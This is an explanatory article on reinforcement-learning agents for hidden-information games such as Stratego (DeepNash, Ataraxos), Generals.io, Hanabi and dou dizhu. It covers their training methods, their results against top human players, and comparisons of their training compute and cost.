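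Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for two-player zero-sum games in general. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, converges if the step size is at most α/L², where L measures how much a change in the players' policies affects the value of their choices.

In matching pennies, the damping pulls toward an even mix, which is also the equilibrium. In most games, choosing every move equally often is a poor strategy, so constant damping keeps the players away from the equilibrium. DeepNash deals with this by changing the policy that the damping pulls toward, and Ataraxos by gradually weakening the damping.

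### DeepNash

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the rewards of the game during training. When a player takes action a, the player's reward becomes

r − η ln(π(a) / π_target(a)),

where π is the player's current policy, π_target is the policy that the damping pulls toward, and η sets the strength of the pull. An action that the player chooses more often than the target policy does earns less. The opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

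The agent trains on the modified game until its policy settles. That policy becomes the new target, and training starts again. In Perolat and colleagues' example, both players of matching pennies start with a target of 99.9 percent heads, and η is 0.2. The first round settles at 89.6 percent heads for one player and 26.3 percent for the other. The same formula gives about 47 and 39 percent for the second round, and about 48 and 50 percent for the third.

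*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) provided the theory behind DeepNash. It shows that a common type of learning keeps returning close to where it started, and that modifying the rewards can make it converge. The proofs assume exact calculations, which a neural network can only approximate. Stratego is too large for anyone to compute how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium.

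DeepNash trained without human games and did not search during matches. It learned to bluff, and in one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the top-ranked Marshal, which only the Spy can capture by attacking, and lost the Spy by attacking the Scout with it.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a board game website, and placed third in the yearly and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight older programs. DeepMind (2022) wrote of "mastering Stratego" when it announced these results.

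The ranking exaggerated DeepNash's strength. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, which introduced Ataraxos, that most players had left Gravon by then and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of one. Sokota and colleagues built the rival program, but a later result supports their criticism. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games against visitors and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

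### How Ataraxos trains

Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. The setup network fills the starting squares one at a time, and each choice depends on the pieces already placed. Both networks are transformers, with 12.6 million and 14.7 million parameters, and both start from random play.

In each training round, every GPU runs 1,536 games at once and plays 202 moves in each. With 16 GPUs, this produces about 5 million moves. The move network then learns from them by minimizing

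−(PPO's objective) + 0.1 × KL(π, π_old) + α × KL(π, π_random),

along with the error in its predictions of who will win. PPO's objective is the same clipped formula that OpenAI Five used, again with ε = 0.2. The second term limits how far one round can change the policy. The third is the damping, and it pulls the policy toward picking a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. AlphaStar had a similar penalty, but it kept the agent close to human play.

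In round t, the strength of the damping is

α = 0.05 / t^0.3.

The damping falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over the run's roughly 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which largely controls the size of the updates, stays at its maximum for about 2,300 rounds and then gradually falls to a twentieth of that maximum. The agent therefore takes large steps while the damping is strong and small steps once it is weak.

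The agent remained underdeveloped when the researchers weakened the damping too slowly. When they weakened it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but its play became too predictable. It then had little capacity to learn more and was often easy to exploit.

No one has proved that this schedule leads to an equilibrium. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), magnetic mirror descent with constant damping does not reach one, and no convergence result is known for damping that weakens over time.

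### Learning only from the moves that matter

Most moves in a long Stratego game hardly affect who wins. After each round, Ataraxos estimates the advantage of every move and trains only on the quarter with the largest advantages, positive or negative. If four moves have advantages of 0.01, −0.30, 0.02 and −0.03, it trains only on the second.

This made each training round about 2.5 times as fast. The agent also learned more from each game and ended up stronger, which Sokota and colleagues say they can't yet explain. One possibility is that small estimated advantages are mostly noise. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) found that the same technique halved the cost of a training iteration in that game.

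The setup network works differently. It learns from every arrangement whose game has finished, and it judges each one by the final result.

### Searching without seeing the board

After self-play, the researchers trained a third network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. The training data came from Ataraxos's games against itself, in which the identities of the hidden pieces are known. This network has 57 million parameters, about twice as many as the other two combined.

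Before each move in a match, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from this network. If it has 25 legal moves, it draws about 40 arrangements and tries every move with each of them, which makes 1,000 short simulated games. In each game, the move network plays both sides for 40 moves and then estimates who is winning. Ataraxos averages the estimates for each legal move to get that move's value, q.

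Ataraxos then applies one more damped learning update, only for the position on the board:

π_search ∝ (e^q × π_random^α × π^β)^(1/(α+β)),

with α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. Suppose the move network gives two moves probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and the simulations value them at 0.10 and 0.12. If random play would choose either move equally often, the update raises the second move from 40 to 63 percent. Ataraxos picks its move at random from the new probabilities, so it remains hard to predict.

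Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search contributes.

| Version | GPU seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| 200 simulated games of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Full search that assumes the opponent has played at random | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Full search with β = 0 | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The full search adds 123 Elo points, which on the standard scale means winning about two-thirds of games against the move network alone. The search can also make play worse, as the last row shows. It evaluates moves as if the opponent will play as Ataraxos would. With β = 0, nothing keeps the search close to the move network's policy, so it picks moves that work only against that kind of opponent.

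Because the search mimics a single learning update, there is a limit to how much extra computing time can improve it. Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas from *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026), which used another kind of search to reach superhuman level in Fog of War chess, a version of chess where players see only part of the board.

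### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks in 2025. The researchers told him that the program wouldn't adapt to his play. They paid him a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85 percent. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to that year's world championship.

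This was a better test than OpenAI Five's two games against OG or AlphaStar's anonymous games online, because Niemeijer knew he was playing the program and had time to prepare between games. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

The series doesn't rule out a hidden weakness like KataGo's, though, and nobody appears to have trained an adversary against Ataraxos to find one. Players who want to look for flaws can study all 20 games in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

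### Where the savings came from

Ataraxos trained by self-play for one week on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and its network for predicting hidden pieces trained for four days on four of them, for a total of 128 GPU-days. Ataraxos finished 163 million games and played 208 billion steps. DeepNash's cost is less certain. Its paper lists 1,024 TPU nodes for training, and one of its authors told Sokota and colleagues from memory that training took two to three months on third-generation TPUs.

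| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at 2025 rental prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 | about 500 |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | about 30 |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion | 100 or more |

A faster chip or simulator lets a program play more games a day but doesn't reduce the number it needs. The 30-fold reduction in games therefore reflects better learning. Ataraxos also became much stronger than DeepNash, so the reduction may understate the improvement, unless DeepNash had stopped improving long before its run ended.

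The cost per game fell by the remaining factor of about 500 / 30 ≈ 17. Part of this comes from training on only a quarter of the moves, which is also an improvement in the learning method. The cost per training example fell by a factor of about 500 / 100 = 5. This split is rough because Ataraxos still has to play the moves it doesn't learn from.

The factor of 5 combines newer chips, different rental prices, faster software and differences between the networks, and no published experiment separates them. The researchers wrote their own simulator to run on the GPUs, with a target of roughly 10 million moves a second. During training, the whole system averaged

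208 × 10^9 / 604,800 seconds ≈ 344,000 steps a second.

Most of the time went into running and training the move network, so an even faster simulator would have saved little.

It is also hard to tell which improvements produced the factor of 30. Sokota and colleagues repeated the training without the falling learning rate, without the weakening damping, and without the selection of moves. All three mattered in tests with three runs each. In single runs, the agent's progress leveled off when random setups replaced the learned ones, and the agent was much weaker when trained without several GPUs working together, so even this cheap method benefited from more hardware. The team didn't readjust the other settings after each removal, so the tests may exaggerate what each part contributes.

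None of these tests covers the information the networks receive. Ataraxos gets 487 grids of data about the board, while DeepNash got 82. Many of the grids record what an experienced player would watch for, such as which pieces have threatened, avoided or protected others. Some of the gain in learning may therefore come from human knowledge of Stratego. A direct match might have shown the difference in strength between the programs, but DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works.

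### Three other games

The same team trained programs for three other games with hidden information. One of them, Barrage Stratego, uses only eight pieces a side, so games are shorter and luck matters more. The Barrage program took about 50 GPU-days to train and played series of 50 games against three of the world's four top-ranked players.

| Opponent | Search | Wins–losses–draws |
|---|---|---|
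| Axel Hangg, ranked 4th | No | 29–17–4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd | No | 36–12–2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | No | 26–21–3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | Yes | 31–14–5 |

Niemeijer did worse in the second series even though he had already played 50 games against a similar version. His first series was close enough that luck could have decided it.

In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to play cards in the right order, but each player can see only the others' cards. The programs set new records for every number of players, and each took three days to train on a single GPU. Search helped most with five players, raising the share of perfect games from 27 to 58 percent when all five used it. The two-player program needed about a hundredth of the computation used to set the previous record.

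*Dou dizhu* is a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two. After about nine GPU-days of training, the program beat PerfectDou, the previous best, by an average of 0.2 points a deal, or 0.15 without search. In testing, the Hanabi and *dou dizhu* programs played only with or against other programs, so these results don't show how they compare with expert human players.

The team used the same basic method for all of these games but adjusted it for each one. In Barrage Stratego, for example, it kept the move network's learning rate constant, although lowering the rate had been important in the full game.

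## Generals.io: a real-time strategy game mastered on four GPUs

Straka and colleagues used a training method similar to the one for Stratego on Generals.io, a browser game in which both players move every half second instead of taking turns with time to think. In 2026 their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 after seven days of training on four GPUs. It learned without human games, played only against its current version, and earned a reward only for winning. But Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, and it takes so little compute to simulate that the agent could play about 40 billion turns in that week.

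### A small strategy game

Two players each start with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Whoever captures the other's general wins. On each turn, a player can move either half of the army units in one cell, or all but one of them, to a neighboring cell. When units enter an enemy cell, the two armies cancel out one for one, and the attacker takes the cell if any of its units are left.

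A general produces one unit every other turn, and every 50 turns each plain cell a player owns gains one unit. Players can also use 40 to 50 units to capture a neutral castle, which then produces units as fast as a general. The castle takes 80 to 100 turns, or 40 to 50 seconds, to replace those units, and the player is open to attack in the meantime. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each side has.

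Like StarCraft II, Generals.io rewards scouting, a growing economy and well-timed attacks, but it has only one kind of unit and players don't construct buildings. The agent's network chooses among at most 23 × 23 × 9 = 4,761 options per turn, compared with about 10^26 for AlphaStar. Each side can move at most once every half second, so the agent can't win battles through bursts of superhuman speed.

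### Is plain self-play enough?

AlphaStar drew its training opponents from a league of agents. Many researchers thought that plain self-play, in which an agent plays only against its current version, was too unreliable for games with hidden information, because the agent can cycle through the same strategies without improving overall.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested that belief on five smaller games. Four were versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces, and the fifth was a form of Liar's Dice. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. That is large for a test game but small enough to compute exploitability exactly, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

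They compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent. The other four were designed for games with hidden information: a neural version of fictitious play, a method that builds a population of best responses, a method based on minimizing regret, and the method DeepMind used for DeepNash. For every game and algorithm, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five another ten times:

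5 × 7 × (50 × 3 + 5 × 10) = 7,000 runs.

The runs took more than 345,000 CPU-hours. The three general methods did best and were about equally good. Fictitious play and DeepNash's method matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and the other two were mostly far behind.

PPO's poor results in earlier studies may have come from a single setting, the weight of its entropy bonus. This bonus rewards the agent for spreading out its action probabilities, which pulls it toward random play, as the damping in Ataraxos does. Weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

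Rudolph and colleagues expected this outcome and tuned the competing methods themselves, and some of the researchers had helped develop magnetic mirror descent. They published every run so that others could check for bias. They also caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each competing approach, and that preliminary tests suggested all the methods would keep improving past the 10-million-step limit.

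### The 2025 agent and Human.exe

For years the strongest Generals.io program was Human.exe, which a hobbyist wrote without machine learning. Each turn, it checks about thirty plans in a fixed order and plays the first one that applies. It also tracks where hidden enemy armies might be.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained a slightly stronger agent called zero v3. It first learned by imitating 16,320 games involving strong players, which they selected from 347,000 recordings. It then trained with PPO for 36 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. They added the parts of the training one at a time and had each pair of versions play 2,000 games.

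| Version | Win rate against the version above it | Win rate against imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | – |
| With self-play | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| With shaped rewards as well | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| With a pool of three past versions as well | 70.2% | 73.6% |

Each version beat the one before it in about 70 percent of games, but the last version did no better than its predecessor against the imitation agent. Without shaped rewards, self-play produced an agent that attacked constantly, and experienced players could fend off the attacks. The full agent reached the top 25 on the site's ranking and won 54.8 percent of 529 games against Human.exe. It won about one game in ten against the top five players.

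### The 2026 recipe

The new agent's network is a transformer with 15.35 million parameters. It divides the board into squares of three by three cells and compares them with one another. It also receives the opponent's land and army totals for the last 512 turns. Human knowledge still shaped the inputs, though not the rewards, since they include hand-designed features that record, for example, where the agent last saw an enemy army and how long ago.

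In each training round, every GPU plays 512 games at once for 512 turns, so the four GPUs together produce

4 × 512 × 512 = 1,048,576 turns.

The agent learns with PPO from both sides of each game. The weight of the entropy bonus starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.006 by round 38,000. Straka and colleagues entered the version from that round in matches. By then the agent had played about 4 × 10^10 turns, or 630 years at the game's normal speed.

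Straka (2026) did not discount later rewards when training the agent in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. Straka explains that a discount makes a losing agent stall to postpone its defeat instead of risking a comeback, and makes a winning agent take needless risks to finish sooner.

A randomly playing agent almost never finds the enemy general on a full-size board, so an agent that began training there would have hardly any wins to learn from. The 2025 agent got past this problem by imitating people. The new one started with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, close enough to capture one by chance. The distance increased each time the agent won at least 60 percent of 512 test games against a random player, and over five stages it reached the full game's 17 to 28 steps.

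In matches, the researchers used an average of the network's parameters over time instead of the latest ones. After every round, they updated each averaged parameter θ̄ with the current value θ:

θ̄ ← 0.999 × θ̄ + 0.001 × θ.

If a parameter's average is 2 and its current value is 3, the average rises only to 2.001. The average mostly reflects the last thousand or so rounds.

### Two months on the public ladder

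From April 8 to June 8, 2026, the agent played ranked games on the Generals.io site. It ran on a laptop without a GPU and typically took 32 milliseconds per move. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 percent. The table also includes later games against the two strongest human players, up to September 20.

| Opponent | Won–lost | Win rate |
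|---|---|---|
| All human players, April to June | 877–192 | 82.0% |
| Human players rated 100 or higher, April to June | 110–48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe | 13–0 | 100% |
| zero v3 | 22–1 | 95.7% |

The one loss to zero v3 came from a connection failure. Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ranked games. The agent came first by every method, but its lead was less certain when the ratings gave more weight to recent games. In the least favorable case, there was a 25 percent chance that another player was at least as strong. The direct results against the top two players are more convincing. A player of equal strength would do at least as well as 32–18 only about 3 percent of the time, and would almost never reach 189–67.

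Mithraaaa's 256 games are also better evidence about weaknesses than most tests of earlier systems. N0tail thought fifty games would be enough to work out OpenAI Five. Mithraaaa played five times as many against one unchanging agent and still lost almost three-quarters of them. However, these were ordinary ranked games rather than a prepared series, and the researchers did not train an adversary like the one that beat KataGo.

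Other programs soon caught up. By the time Straka wrote his account, he had released the simulator and the agent, and the agent had dropped to second place on the ladder. Arnold (2026) placed third of 116 in a bot contest with modified rules, after one week and with about $1,000 worth of computing. The creator of the winning bot also had the top-ranked bot on Generals.io.

### What averaging, filtering and shaping contributed

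Straka and colleagues tested averaging by playing the averaged network against the latest one at 39 stages in each of three full-size runs. The averaged network was weaker for the first few thousand rounds, while it still contained much of the untrained network. From round 4,000 on, it was stronger in every test, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which means winning about 59 percent of games. By round 39,000 its lead had shrunk to 32 Elo points.

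They suggest that the average smooths out abrupt changes and preserves responses to strategies the agent no longer meets in training. Fictitious self-play has a similar aim, but it averages strategies, and averaging parameters instead carries no guarantee. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *EMAgnet*. In small games where they could measure exploitability exactly, the averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one. However, they also used the average during training, as a target the agent had to stay close to.

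They did this because an entropy bonus pulls the agent toward every action, including hopeless ones. In one of their games, a player must cross a small grid to select rock, paper or scissors, and forfeits if it doesn't get there. With a strong bonus, the agent wandered and forfeited. With a bonus weak enough for it to arrive, it nearly always made the same choice. With a pull toward its own average instead, it learned to mix the three. The bonus worked well enough in Generals.io, but this problem could matter more in larger games, where a greater share of the possible actions are bad.

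The second addition was Ataraxos's filter, which limits training to the quarter of moves with the largest advantages. The researchers compared four settings, with five 24-hour runs per setting, each on one Nvidia H200 GPU.

| Share of moves used | Training rounds in 24 hours | Average final Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 |

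Training on a quarter of the moves more than doubled the number of rounds. After the same number of turns, the agents were about equally strong, so the benefit came from faster rounds. Ataraxos, by contrast, also learned more from each game. Many moves in Generals.io come after the winner is clear, so leaving them out loses little. The 25 percent setting was the least reliable. Two of its five runs were slow to start improving, and one of them ended below every unfiltered run.

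To test shaped rewards, the researchers added φ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each move, where φ rises with the agent's lead in land and army. An agent that goes from an equal army to a 20 percent lead immediately gains about 0.12, but loses it again if the lead disappears. Because φ counts as zero when the game ends, the extra rewards from any given position add up to the same total whatever the agent does next, so they don't change which strategy is best. OpenAI Five's reward for gold lacked this safeguard, so it could change the best strategy.

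Shaping still sped up learning. In four pairs of runs on smaller boards, the agents with shaped rewards led by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours. After 48 hours, the lead averaged 93 points, but two pairs were level and in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further in longer runs. They did not train a shaped agent for the full week, so one might have ended up stronger or reached the same level sooner.

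They also didn't test whether adding human games or a league to the new recipe would speed up learning. Their agent became superhuman without either. Human games, shaped rewards and a pool of past versions had all helped the 2025 agent, which trained on about 143 million samples. The new agent could probably do without them in large part because it played nearly 300 times as many turns, though it also had a different network.

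The final run took 672 GPU-hours, or 28 GPU-days. With the published experiments, the total comes to 148 GPU-days, not counting earlier development.

### How much the fast simulator saved

The simulator for the 2025 agent ran on CPUs, at no more than 8,800 turns a second on a machine with 64 processor threads. The new simulator runs 684,000 turns a second on the same machine and 42.8 million on a single H200 GPU, where it can run 262,144 games at once.

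The final agent used only a small part of this speed. Its training averaged

4 × 10^10 turns / 604,800 seconds ≈ 66,000 turns a second

across all four GPUs. About eight of the 64-thread machines could have produced that many turns with the old simulator, though sending data back and forth between CPUs and GPUs would have caused further delays. At the speeds measured for a few hundred games at once, the new simulator needed about a tenth of a second in a round of 16 seconds. The rest went mainly into running and training the network, so an even faster simulator would have made almost no difference.

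*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap between simulation speed and training speed for its simplified GPU version of StarCraft II's combat. In one scenario, the original engine ran 83 steps a second, while the GPU version ran 2.7 million with 10,000 battles at once. A single training run with PPO became only 31 times as fast.

### From a small grid to StarCraft II

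The new combat simulator leaves out StarCraft II's economy and base building, and nobody appears to have moved the full game to a GPU. At 83 steps a second, one copy of the original engine would take 15 years to play 40 billion steps. Dota 2 is also slow to simulate. OpenAI reported in 2018 that its game logic takes milliseconds per tick, compared with nanoseconds for chess or Go. Straka and colleagues could check their Generals.io simulator by replaying 10,000 recorded games and comparing every cell after every turn. Rebuilding Dota 2 with all its heroes and items, and keeping up with its frequent updates, would be far more work.

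Self-play would also be harder to get started in StarCraft II. In Generals.io, placing the two generals close together lets even random moves produce wins. A StarCraft II player has to gather resources and construct buildings before it can train an army, and moving the bases closer together doesn't shorten those steps. In DeepMind's small experiments, agents hardly learned to play StarCraft II without training on human games.

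Plain self-play may also work better in Generals.io because every unit is the same. StarCraft II has many units that counter one another, which gives an agent more ways to cycle between strategies without improving overall. The new simulator supports two-against-two games and free-for-alls with more players, but the researchers have trained agents only for one-against-one play, so they have not tested the method on teamwork, which is central to Dota 2.

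## The training costs in common units

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each took around 10^23 FLOP to train, which would have cost millions of dollars at public rental prices. The agents that beat the best human players at Stratego in 2025 and at Generals.io in 2026 cost a few thousand dollars each to train. Newer chips account for a factor of about seven in the difference. The rest comes mainly from better learning methods and, for Generals.io, from a simpler game.

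In the table, (r) marks figures that the developers reported or that follow from reported figures by multiplication. Figures marked (e) are estimates that rely on a further assumption, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

| System | Hardware and days | Device-days | Training FLOP | Experience | Human data | Level reached | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag agents | – | – | 3.5 × 10^19 (e) | 130 years (e) | None | Beat experienced amateurs | Two against two |
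| OpenAI Five | 480–1,536 GPUs, 180 days (r) | 145,000 (e) | 6.7 × 10^22 (r) | 45,000 years (r) | Item lists | Beat the world champions 2–0 | 17 of 117 heroes |
| AlphaStar | 384 TPUs, 44 days (r) | 16,896 (r) | 1–2 × 10^23 (e) | 13,000 years (e) | 971,000 games | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Limits on camera and speed |
| Honor of Kings agent | 320 GPUs, 14 days (r) | 4,480 (r) | – | – | Win records, to balance teams | Won 40 of 42 matches against professionals | 40 of 101 heroes |
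| TStarBot-X | 144 GPUs, 57 days (r) | 8,208 (r) | 2 × 10^22 (e) | 20 billion steps (e) | 309,571 games | Won 11 of 12 games against Grandmasters | One race, one map |
| SCC | Up to 58 days (r) | – | – | 30 years per agent (r) | 105,034 games | Beat two professionals 2–0 | One race, one map against people |
| DeepNash | 1,024 TPU nodes, 2–3 months (e) | 61,000–92,000 (e) | 2–3 × 10^23 (e) | 5.5 billion games (r) | None | Third on a small online ladder | None |
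| Ataraxos | 16 GPUs, 7 days; 4 GPUs, 4 days (r) | 128 (r) | 4 × 10^21 (e) | 163 million games (r) | None | Beat the top player 15–1, with 4 draws | None |
| Generals.io agent | 4 GPUs, 7 days (r) | 28 (r) | 8 × 10^20 (e) | 630 years (r) | None | Beat the top two players | One against one |

The FLOP estimates for TStarBot-X, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent assume that the GPUs ran at a third of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. These estimates are probably too high, because small networks seldom keep a large GPU that busy.

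OpenAI Five's device-days cover only the GPUs that updated the network. OpenAI changed the number of these GPUs during the run, so the total is estimated from its second agent, Rerun. Rerun used 512 such GPUs for 55 days (28,160 GPU-days) and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute. At the same rate, OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days come to about 145,000 GPU-days.

### OpenAI Five in FLOP

OpenAI reported its compute directly, so the conversion takes one step:

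770 petaflop/s-days × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI training runs, gives a rule of thumb for checking this figure in its guide *Estimation*. For many networks, training takes about six operations per parameter for each example. Two are the multiplication and addition that produce the network's output, and the other four are used to work out how to change the parameter.

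OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second of game time, so 45,000 years of play contain about 1.07 × 10^13 steps. Five copies of the network acted at each step, which gives

6 × 159 million × 5 × 1.07 × 10^13 ≈ 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is about three quarters of OpenAI's figure, which is close for such a rough method.

### AlphaStar in FLOP

DeepMind reported only hardware and time:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days = 16,896 TPU-days.

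Converting this to FLOP requires the speed of a "TPU", which can mean either a chip or a board of four chips. Google's third-generation TPU board has a peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second, and each chip, which has two cores, has a quarter of that. The result also depends on utilization, the share of peak speed the hardware reaches, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50 percent for typical large training runs.

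| Meaning of "TPU" | 30% utilization | 33% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip (two cores) | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| One board (eight cores) | 1.8 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest. "TPU" almost certainly means a board here, since Han and colleagues count 3,072 cores in AlphaStar's system, or eight for each of its 384 TPUs.

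At 33 percent utilization, AlphaStar therefore used about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Half of its TPUs only computed moves in the training games, work that OpenAI's total excludes. The half that updated the networks used about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 1.1 × 10^23 in Epoch AI's database.

On this basis AlphaStar took about one and a half times as much compute as OpenAI Five. That difference is within the margin of error, since even the estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" can be off by a factor of three. AlphaStar's total also covers twelve agents, compared with one for OpenAI Five.

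### What the runs would have cost to rent

In 2019 The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* priced AlphaStar's final run at Google's list price of $8 an hour for an eight-core TPU:

384 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours × $8 = $3,244,032.

The article calls these units chips, but it also gives each of them eight cores, so the sum is right for boards.

The sum leaves out the processors that ran StarCraft II. AlphaStar used about 50,400 CPU cores for 44 days, or 53 million core-hours. These were preemptible cores, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back at any time. At an assumed price of one cent per core-hour, they would add about $530,000. The sum also excludes the imitation training, the January 2019 league, the smaller experiments and salaries. But DeepMind probably paid well below the list price for Google's machines.

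OpenAI does not appear to have published what OpenAI Five cost to train. The GPUs that updated its network ran for 145,000 GPU-days, which would have cost about $3.5 million at an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour. Berner and colleagues put these GPUs at about 30 percent of spending, so the whole run would have cost around $12 million.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 for 128 GPU-days, or at most $2.60 per GPU-hour. At that price, the final run of the Generals.io agent would have cost about $1,700.

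### Why the cost fell

Stratego is the best case for separating the causes of differences in training cost, because DeepNash and Ataraxos both learned this game and their costs at 2025 prices differ by a factor of about 500.

DeepNash's estimated cost works out to about $2 an hour per TPU node. That is a quarter of the 2019 price of an eight-core, four-chip board, so a node was probably a single chip, with a peak speed of 105 trillion operations a second. Ataraxos's H100 GPUs cost $2.60 an hour each and have a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, which makes them about seven times as fast per dollar. This compares only peak speeds, and the two programs may have used different shares of them.

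**Learning methods.** Ataraxos needed about 30 times fewer games than DeepNash, and skipping the less important moves made its training rounds about 2.5 times as fast. Together with the chips, this gives

7 × 30 × 2.5 = 525.

The close match with 500 is partly luck, since each factor is a rough estimate and the calculation ignores differences between the networks and the software. But the calculation suggests that better learning saved about ten times as much as better chips did.

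Gains of this size have occurred elsewhere. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to match the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made the same computation about 11 times cheaper. The 44-fold figure counts all of AlexNet's training, although the network had almost reached its final accuracy after two thirds of it. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

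In Go, Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute. AlphaZero's whole run used 4.4 times less compute, and it drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8.

More recent comparisons also show large gains in efficiency. KataGo used about a fiftieth of the chip time of ELF OpenGo. The 30-fold reduction in Stratego training games took three years, equivalent to halving every seven months. That is faster than in image recognition, but the estimate is based on only two programs, and the first may have been unusually wasteful.

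Hernandez and Brown point out that comparisons like these miss the ideas that made the first success possible, because the comparisons start only once somebody has reached a given level. They guess that simply scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for Atari games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did.

**Simulators.** Faster simulators saved less money than their speed suggests. Running the games took about 30 percent of OpenAI's spending on OpenAI Five, so even a free simulator would have made training only 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times cheaper. For Generals.io, the old simulator would have needed about eight 64-thread machines for a week. At one cent per thread-hour, that would have added around $860 to a GPU bill of $1,700, making the total about 1.5 times as high. The fast simulator also made the work much more convenient, because one machine could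 run everything.

**Easier games.** By the estimates in the table, the Generals.io agent used less than a hundredth of AlphaStar's compute. This can't count as a gain in efficiency, because no single method has mastered both games and so nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from the games themselves. Differences in difficulty can have a large effect even within one game. In Hex, each extra row and column increases the compute sevenfold.

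### From the largest runs to some of the smallest

Game-playing programs once required some of the largest training runs of any kind. OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger sample of 123 systems and found slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months from 2010 to 2022. It also identified a separate group of very large runs by companies, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months.

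The 13 game-playing systems in the study showed no consistent trend in training compute. They ranged from huge corporate projects to small academic ones, and different games may need very different amounts of compute.

The early part of this history depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, but estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of more than 150. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) named AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models to exceed 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, which published that report, now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

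The lower figure probably counts only updates to the network and leaves out the searches during self-play. Epoch AI's figure for KataGo, 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, supports this explanation. KataGo trained for about 510 GPU-days, so the GPUs would have run at less than half a percent of their peak speed unless the figure omits most of the computation.

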